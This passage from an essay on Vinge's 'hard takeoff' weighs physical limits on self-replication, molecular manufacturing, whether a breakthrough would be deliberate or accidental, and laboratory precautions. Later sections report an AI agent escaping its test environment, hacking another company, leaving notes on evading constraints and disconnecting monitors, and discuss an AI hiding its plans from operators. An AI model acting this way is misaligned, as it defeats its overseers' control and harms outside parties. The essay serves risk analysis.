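These are rates in good conditions, and no population keeps them up for 40 doublings. A kilogram of bacteria would grow to a billion tonnes within a day if it didn't run out of food first.

Small things generally copy themselves faster than large ones. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, plotted replication time against mass for 126 species and nine actual or proposed machines, and fitted the line

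t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4)

with t in seconds and M in kilograms. On this line, a one-kilogram replicator takes about 206 days. One that takes 2.5 hours weighs some 65 times as much as a typical bacterium, which is still far too small to see. Freitas and Merkle think it likely that nanotechnology could be at least 10 to 100 times more efficient than biology at the same size. If it were 100 times faster, for example, a replicator that took 2.5 hours could weigh about 6.5 milligrams. The line describes past organisms and designs, so it isn't a law, but it suggests that anything resembling a factory is on the wrong scale for Vinge.

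### The industrial explosion

Forethought uses the term "industrial explosion" for a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. It describes three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold through better workers, better-run firms and more people doing manual work. Robots then replace the workers, and eventually very small machines replace the robots.

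Forethought uses two methods to estimate an initial doubling time of about a year for the robot stage. First, American manufacturing produces roughly half the value of its physical capital each year, so it could copy that capital in about two years, or faster with better management. Second, a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year pays for itself in five months. This assumes the factories already exist, and having to build new ones quickly raises the estimate to about a year. Elsewhere Forethought gives the doubling time as "a few years", so the estimate is rough.

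Experience should make robots cheaper, and Forethought expects their number to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. Based on living things, it takes days or weeks as the eventual lower limit on the doubling time, though in its middle calculation the doubling time falls to a few hours by the time there are 10¹⁴ robots using about 5 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

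That might seem to rescue Vinge's timescale, but it matters how long the earlier doublings take. Suppose the first one takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three. Going from 100,000 robots to 10¹⁴ takes 30 doublings, and the total time is

3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/512) ≈ 6 years

The last 100 hours would include more than four doublings, a huge amount of construction, but people would already have watched robots multiply for six years.

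Binder reaches a similar starting speed using US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. He uses them to calculate how fast an economy could grow if it reinvested everything and robots did all the work. Growth would be slower until then, because today's economy has few robots and few spare machine tools to make them with. He expects total output to take several years to double for the first time. The reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Binder's work shows such explosive growth is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. Even if it happened, it would be far too slow for the hard takeoff Vinge describes.

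Better technology would help, but making things takes energy. In his series, Binder estimates how quickly a solar power system could produce the energy used to build it, its energy payback time. He imagines panels like thin plastic sheeting, which robots unroll on the ground and replace after a year. With batteries and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines, the payback time would be about 10 days. If nothing else used energy, the system could double every 7 days. Including the factories that make its parts raises the doubling time to 13 days, and including processing and construction delays raises it to 16.

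More intelligence could shorten these times only so far, because chemistry sets a minimum energy for making each material. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum. Even if every material took only the minimum energy, and the system needed no batteries, transmission lines or factories, Binder's panels would take at least about seven hours to double. Machinery that doubles every 2.5 hours would need much lighter panels or another source of energy.

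### Could molecular manufacturing remove these limits?

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written about nanotechnology since the 1980s, proposed machines that build products by placing reactive molecules in exact positions. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* compares these machines to a super-fast 3D printer that works atom by atom. Freitas reports Drexler's calculation that such a manufacturing system could produce its own mass in about 1,000 seconds. Freitas estimates that a much simpler replicator, with about 70 million atoms, might copy itself in 100 seconds.

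Yudkowsky relies on this possibility when he argues that a superintelligence wouldn't have to wait for ordinary industry. He says it could design the first molecular machines by thinking, get people or existing laboratories to make them, and have those machines build the rest. If he and Drexler are right, the industrial forecasts of years apply only to an AI that builds things roughly the way people do.

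The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought Drexler's assemblers were physically impossible. *Drexler Smalley Debate*, an exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News*, gives his two main objections. The "fat fingers" problem is that the manipulators are made of atoms, so there isn't room for enough of them around a reaction. The "sticky fingers" problem is that an atom may bond to the manipulator and not come off.

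Drexler replied in an open letter on the Foresight Institute's website that his assemblers neither have nor need such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines inside cells, position reactive molecules without them. Smalley then argued that controlled chemistry of this kind needs water, as it does in cells. According to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler said in June 2004 that he had found no scientist willing to endorse this argument.

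Drexler's reply is good evidence that molecular machines are possible in general, since every living cell contains them. It is much weaker evidence that his own machines are possible, because they are supposed to build a far wider range of products, in stiffer materials and without water. Enzymes don't show that anyone can build such machines, or that the machines would copy themselves in 1,000 seconds.

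*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* tries to avoid the dispute by arguing that animals already show a largely self-contained industrial base could double every one to three days without atomic precision. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Industrial Explosion* imagines growing masses of something like fruit flies and reshaping them, as metamorphosis does, into large living robots that could build factories and mines. But flies need food that something else has grown, so their doubling time isn't that of a whole economy. Even at one to three days per doubling, 40 doublings would take six weeks to four months.

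Molecular machines would still need energy and materials. In the last of 40 doublings, they would have to add half a billion tonnes in 2.5 hours. Freitas uses Drexler's figure of about 100 megajoules for each kilogram of product, which gives

(5 × 10¹¹ kg × 10⁸ J/kg) ÷ 9,000 s ≈ 5.6 × 10¹⁵ watts

This is about 300 times the world's present power use and 3 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth. Drexler thinks the energy needed could in theory be a thousand times lower, but Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this. Replicators could get both energy and carbon by consuming plants. If the plants were like wood, the last doubling would use up more than 2.5 billion tonnes of them.

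Scarce elements could slow replication too. Freitas found that some designs contain so much more sulphur than their surroundings that collecting it could take up to 41 times as long as the copying itself. A replicator that could otherwise copy itself in 1,000 seconds would then need over 11 hours, and 40 doublings would take 19 days. A different design might avoid the problem. Distance also limits the spread. Replicators drifting at 10 metres a second from a single place could travel only 3,600 kilometres in 100 hours, enough to reach about 8 per cent of the Earth's surface.

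Freitas is best known for calculating that replicators consuming all life on Earth would need about 20 months to keep their waste heat from warming the planet by more than 4°C. This doesn't rule out a billion tonnes in hours, because a billion tonnes is only 0.02 per cent of the living matter in his estimate. McCluskey also pointed out that replicators could destroy living things without fully converting them. They could do damage that people would regard as total before releasing most of the heat, so limits on building offer little protection against destruction.

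### Can thinking replace experiments?

Nobody has built a general-purpose molecular assembler, so a system trying to build one within days would have to invent it first. Many people doubt that intelligence is enough for this, because experiments take time. For example, Binder's solar design uses a battery catalyst that would have to last a year but has so far lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, and thinking faster doesn't make the catalyst age faster. Titanium producers still use an old, energy-intensive process because every attempt to replace it has failed.

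The usual reply is that better theory and simulation reduce the number of experiments needed. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of many proteins within minutes, whereas laboratories often needed months or years to determine one. A good designer can also avoid questions that take a long time to answer. For example, a machine that copies itself within hours doesn't have to last a year, so nobody needs to test whether it would.

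The number of experiments matters less than how many must be done in sequence. A thousand day-long experiments could all finish in one day if none depended on the others and there were enough equipment. If each depended on the last, they would take almost three years. Simulations that replaced 99 per cent of them would cut this to 10 days, which is still too slow, since only four such experiments could be done in sequence in 100 hours.

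AlphaFold became accurate by learning from more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over about fifty years. No comparable data exist for Drexler's kind of machinery, because nobody has built any. A superintelligence might calculate the chemistry from basic physics instead, and it could surely learn more from each experiment than people do. But to succeed within days, it would have to get nearly everything right before its first test.

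A single replicator of the size Freitas describes would need about 99 doublings to multiply into a billion tonnes of replicators, or 27 hours at 1,000 seconds each. That leaves about three days for designing, testing and building the first one. This problem would largely disappear if people had already developed molecular manufacturing. The existing manufacturing capacity would be a physical overhang, like the spare hardware that might make a sudden rise in AI capability possible.

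### What could happen by Friday

| Change within 100 hours | Is it possible? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Many copies in the developer's data centres | yes, easily | chips the company already has |
| Copies on most of the world's suitable chips | perhaps | owners who agree, or fail to stop it in time |
| Widespread digital disruption | quite plausibly | attack being easier than defence |
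| Lasting control of digital systems and money | doubtful | operators and rival AI systems being unable to undo it |
| A lead that nobody can reverse | perhaps | people being unable or unwilling to cut off power and chips |
| A billion tonnes of new machinery | almost certainly not | fast molecular replicators that already exist or need hardly any experiments |

Vinge's "within hours" is therefore most defensible if transforming the world means that people lose control of what happens next. A few digital takeovers or hasty decisions could cause that in an afternoon, while people's physical surroundings looked the same. If the physical world also has to change, the 100 hours are enough only with a technology that nobody has built and that may be impossible.

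## How does a deliberate breakthrough differ from an accidental one?

A discovery can surprise the people who were looking for it. Bednorz and Müller were looking for a new superconductor, but they had no strong reason to expect more from the sample that worked than from the dozens before it. Wilhelm Röntgen, by contrast, found X-rays by accident in 1895, when a screen began to glow near the glass tubes in which he was studying electric currents.

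A takeoff could be accidental in two senses. The researchers might not be aiming at superhuman intelligence, or they might be aiming at it but not expect this particular experiment to produce it. Whether they are aiming at it and whether they expect it from this experiment are separate questions, so there are four combinations.

| | They expect this experiment to succeed | They don't expect it to succeed |
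|---|---|---|
| **They aim at superhuman intelligence** | A laboratory predicts from smaller tests that its next run will be enough | Vinge's 2008 group succeeds after many failures |
| **They aim at something else** | A government wants to win a war and knows that its new system will be superhuman | An innocent experiment goes far beyond its purpose |

### The scenarios Vinge imagined

Fermi's group was trying to produce a chain reaction and had calculated when to expect it. By contrast, in the passage that Gizmodo quotes from Vinge's 2008 essay, one of the researchers' experiments "finally gets things right", which suggests that earlier attempts had failed and that the researchers had no particular reason to expect this one to succeed.

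Three years earlier, Vinge had described several ways a hard takeoff might begin: a side effect of "some random, innocent experiment", a marketing coup, and the chaotic climax of a military arms race. Deliberate research was not among them. He gave each scenario he listed a single line and remarked that few people would want to be part of any of them.

The innocent experiment is an accident in both senses. The marketing coup is harder to classify, because Vinge added that it might be "inadvertent". A company that only wants more customers might release a product that turns out to be superhuman, or it might know the product is superhuman and release it anyway. In an arms race, both sides might know that their next system could escape their control, and still switch it on for fear that the other side will do so first.

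Vinge's example from fiction was Greg Bear's "Blood Music", a 1983 story about a researcher who makes intelligent cells and injects them into himself to save his work. He wanted the cells to be intelligent, but not to do what they later did to everyone else.

In two of the other scenarios Vinge described to Marshall, nobody builds the superhuman being as a single system. Humanity and its connected machines together form the superhuman being in the Internet scenario, and the networked processors in ordinary objects form it in Digital Gaia. Vinge (2010) estimated that hundreds of thousands of serious researchers were working on the various paths to the singularity, many without knowing it. A designer of wireless thermostats might be one of them. But people add devices to networks over many years, so a network could produce a hard takeoff only if it crossed some threshold that made it suddenly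 far more capable.

### Why success can surprise people who want it

A reader of Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* compared waiting for a breakthrough to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. This takes 20 rolls on average. Even just before the winning roll, the player is right to expect to need 20 more.

A research group can do a little better than the player, because it can cross off the combinations that have failed. But each failure is also a reason to doubt the theory. Suppose the theory leaves 243 combinations to try. At the start, the group thinks there is an even chance that exactly one of them works and an even chance that none does. After n failures,

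chance that the next experiment works = 1 / (486 − n)

chance that the theory is right = (243 − n) / (486 − n)

| Failures so far | Chance that the next experiment works | Chance that the theory is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 486 | 50% |
| 100 | 1 in 386 | 37% |
| 200 | 1 in 286 | 15% |
| 242 | 1 in 244 | 0.4% |

After 242 combinations have failed, the group gives the last one less than a half per cent chance of working, even if it is about to work. A group could therefore search deliberately for years and be less prepared when it succeeds than when it started, because by then it has nearly stopped believing in the theory.

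### Is design or accident more likely?

The best reason to expect a breakthrough to be deliberate is that very few possible designs work, and a theory helps researchers find them. Suppose a design has 15 settings with ten values each, and only one combination works. If 200,000 researchers each tried a random combination every day, they would need about 14 million years to make as many attempts as there are combinations. A theory that fixed ten of the settings and narrowed the other five to three values each would leave only 243 combinations to test.

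Researchers working on something else still keep what works and build on it, as evolution did, rather than trying things at random. In his discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky pointed out that natural selection favoured brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, and produced brains that could also build a nuclear power station. But evolution needed hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals, so it is better evidence that such an accident is possible than that one will happen soon.

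Language models are a quicker example. They learn to translate and write programs because those abilities help them predict text. An accident is therefore much more likely if people are already selecting for something that intelligence helps with. Someone training a model to run a company could stumble on general intelligence more easily than someone training one to recognize birdsong.

Vinge's network scenarios are less convincing because they include nothing like selection or training, and a trillion processors could exchange messages indefinitely without forming a mind. Yudkowsky has long objected to "emergence" as an explanation for this sort of reason. He argues that saying intelligence emerges from many connected parts means little more than that it comes from them somehow. It doesn't tell us which arrangements of parts would be intelligent, or what we should expect to observe.

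This objection is weaker against trained models, because training provides a mechanism by strengthening whatever reduces the error. People have also built capable models even though researchers still can't explain most of what happens inside a large one. People could therefore produce intelligence without understanding it.

The large training runs of 2026 are both deliberate and accidental. Leading laboratories openly aim at AI that surpasses people, and they plan each run in detail. They can often predict a model's average error from smaller runs, but some abilities have emerged at sizes that nobody predicted. Models can also use their abilities in surprising ways. The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* describes how an OpenAI agent slipped out of control during a test of its hacking skill in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI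 had not meant the agent to use that skill on another company.

So many people are now trying to build superhuman intelligence that whoever stumbles on it first will probably be one of them. A biologist or a game designer could still find it by accident, but would have to beat thousands of people who have more chips and are looking in more promising places. Vinge's marketing coup and his deliberate search could even be the same event, since the companies doing the research also sell products.

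A laboratory that could reliably predict success from smaller runs would have seen precursors in those runs, so its takeoff would not be hard in Vinge's full sense. If a single experiment does start a hard takeoff, the most likely case therefore seems to be the one he described in 2008, in which the researchers want the result but don't know it will come that day.

### Would anyone see it coming?

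Vinge thought a hard takeoff would have no obvious precursors. Christiano expects weaker AI systems to visibly change the world first. Yudkowsky expects precursors, but thinks people won't agree on what they mean until it is too late.

Yudkowsky points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, but people leave when they hear an alarm and often ignore smoke. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked groups of three students to fill out a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. A student who was alone responded 75 per cent of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people respond to an alarm because it lets everyone know that everyone else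 knows there may be a fire, so nobody has to worry about looking foolish.

He expects no such alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle the full range of human intellectual work. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but also that chess was easier to automate than many had thought. Anyone can explain away later successes in the same way.

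Experts may be little better at recognizing the signs. According to Yudkowsky, Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. These cases are hand-picked, and Yudkowsky grants that people also said "fifty years" when it really was fifty. He argues that a near breakthrough and a distant one feel the same to someone who can't yet see how to achieve it.

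Even careful surveys can produce unstable forecasts. Yudkowsky describes a survey of 352 AI researchers whose combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. When the question was about automating every occupation, the forecast was 121 years. Readers pointed out that the people asked about occupations had first given dates for several particular jobs, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, a forecast that varies this much with the wording could hardly serve as a warning.

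Yudkowsky thought that one sign researchers were waiting for was an AI that seemed smart in conversation. A later reader of his essay wrote that ChatGPT seemed smart in this way, and asked whether that made it an AGI or whether the impression was wrong. People still disagree about this, much as Yudkowsky predicted.

Christiano would reply that large enough warning signs are hard to ignore. He expects extremely powerful AI to arrive in a world "where crazy stuff is already happening" and where most people are probably alarmed. In his discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky answered that everybody noticed Covid, yet regulators kept to their usual pace, and rich countries didn't rush to build more vaccine factories once they had enough for themselves. He also pointed out that a year before the attacks of 11 September 2001, nobody woke up to a news story a tenth as bad.

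Yudkowsky's further argument applies only to an AI with something to hide. An AI that could conceal 95 per cent of what it was doing would expect to get caught, so it would do nothing suspicious. A version that could conceal everything might act, perhaps only two hours later. The slightly worse version that Christiano expects would exist, but its operators would see a well-behaved system. The argument assumes that the AI has plans that conflict with its operators' plans and understands that it must hide them. These are large assumptions, but if they hold, waiting for visible trouble is a poor strategy.

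The attack on Hugging Face had precursors. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company's technical report on the attack says the behaviour behind it emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier. Sources told The Straits Times that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to get free of OpenAI's internal constraints. Some earlier tests had also ended with monitoring systems disconnected. The reporters couldn't establish whether those events were connected to the attack. They sound like clear warnings now, but a laboratory that runs many tests presumably sees plenty of odd behaviour that leads nowhere. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's view that the difficulty is in interpreting the signs.

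### Who would be there, and how fast could they react?

The four combinations would leave different traces and find people in different states of readiness.

| Situation | Signs beforehand | People present | Secrecy | Precautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at and expected | test results, budgets, orders for chips | a team that is watching for success | likely, because rivals could copy the method | could be complete before the run |
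| Aimed at but not expected that day | a long series of failures | a team expecting another failure | likely | possible, but easy to neglect after many failures |
| Expected but not the aim | internal warnings | people whose main concern is sales or victory | very likely, because others might stop them | possible, but they get in the way of the main goal |
| Neither aimed at nor expected | odd results in some other field | perhaps nobody who understands it | unlikely beforehand, because nobody knows there is a secret | only general ones |

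A deliberate breakthrough can give outsiders as little warning as an accidental one, or even less. Somebody with an innocent purpose has little reason to hide the work and may publish it long before anything dramatic happens. The builders of the atomic bomb could see for years that they were getting closer, but most people first heard of the bomb from the headlines about Hiroshima. Yudkowsky argues that the date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know. Everyone else judges from older or less complete knowledge, so a secret project could be almost finished while outside experts still thought the goal was decades away.

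Even the people running the experiment might not be watching it. An AI agent that tries a new setting every four minutes, as Karpathy's did, runs 120 experiments in an eight-hour night. If the 50th succeeded, the researchers might not see the result until morning.

The July attack gives a rough idea of how long a well-equipped laboratory can take to find out what its own systems have done. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI established on 20 July that its agents had likely carried it out. That was about nine days (216 hours) after the attack began, more than twice as long as Vinge allows for the whole transition. The Straits Times reports that the agent first tried to break out of its test environment around 9 July, and that the threat was over well before OpenAI noticed. People could evidently contain the attack without knowing what was behind it. OpenAI said the report contained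 several inaccuracies but did not specify them.

A single case doesn't show how fast people would react next time, and laboratories now have good reason to monitor their agents more closely. But even after noticing, people would have to work out what was happening, agree on what to do, and do it while the system was still improving.

### What can people prepare before a run?

If a takeoff might leave no time to react, the useful precautions are those completed before the experiment. Laboratories' policies have mostly focused on later stages. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares these policies, lists the typical times for evaluating a model as before deployment, during training and after deployment. Tests during training could catch a gradual rise in ability, but only if they are frequent enough. Vinge's entire transition could happen between weekly tests,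 which are 168 hours apart.

The risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers models that the company has deployed externally and some that are in internal use, where the concern is that they might get around human oversight. That could easily be too late in Vinge's scenario, because the system transforms the world before anyone has decided to release it.

After the July attack, OpenAI began taking more precautions in advance. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was tightening permissions, network access and sandboxing (isolating a program so that it can't affect anything outside) across its research systems. OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) while it strengthened its safeguards.

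Such measures don't depend on anyone predicting which experiment will succeed. A restricted network connection is in place whether researchers expect a superintelligence or a small improvement to a chatbot. However, isolation can fail. For example, the agent that attacked Hugging Face started out in an isolated environment.

Precautions also slow some kinds of research much more than others. A week of checks before a three-month run adds about 8 per cent to the schedule. A small group that plans 243 one-day experiments would double its schedule, from eight months to sixteen, if it spent a day on checks before each one. After 200 failures, with its confidence in the theory down to 15 per cent, it would be very tempted to skip the checks. The group most likely to be surprised therefore also has the strongest reasons to skip them. Byrnes expects small, quick experiments with a neglected method,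 which rules designed for the largest training runs might miss altogether.

### Vinge's preference for openness and smarter people

Vinge cared more about who does the research than about what they check beforehand. He thought there were very good arguments that banning research is futile. In his interview with Orban, he said that suppression usually confines a technology to elites or the military and leaves the planning to self-appointed experts, who are often incompetent. He also doubted that anyone could foresee which developments would be dangerous, and when. He preferred to rely on the hundreds of millions of people connected by the internet, almost all of them well-meaning and many highly intelligent, because he thought their combined wisdom was greater than any elite's.

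This makes good sense during the search, when outsiders have time to examine the work and point out what the researchers have missed. Openness would also narrow the gap in knowledge between the best-informed people and everybody else. But it gives careless groups the same instructions as careful ones, and Yudkowsky hopes the leading project will not publish its theories. Once a hard takeoff had begun, a hundred hours would be far too short for millions of people to reach a considered view.

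Vinge's other hope was intelligence amplification, the use of technology to make people smarter. Thousands of researchers were already working on it in 2005, many without any thought of the singularity. He hoped it would let people keep up as events approached the runaway, so that they could still exercise some thoughtful control.

Vinge's friend Mike Gannis objected that human minds carry millions of years of violent evolution, whereas someone could design a machine without it. Vinge accepted that this inheritance was a real danger. Since nobody could ban secret military work on intelligence amplification, he wanted to encourage public research and spread the benefits as widely as possible. Five years later, he added that extreme amplification would not be especially safe if it happened abruptly, though it could also proceed gradually.

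The AI assistants that researchers now use are arguably an early form of what Vinge had in mind. They help people understand and check more work than they could alone, but they also speed up the AI research that people are trying to keep up with. Vinge allowed for this in 2005, conceding that amplification might not slow the transition at all.
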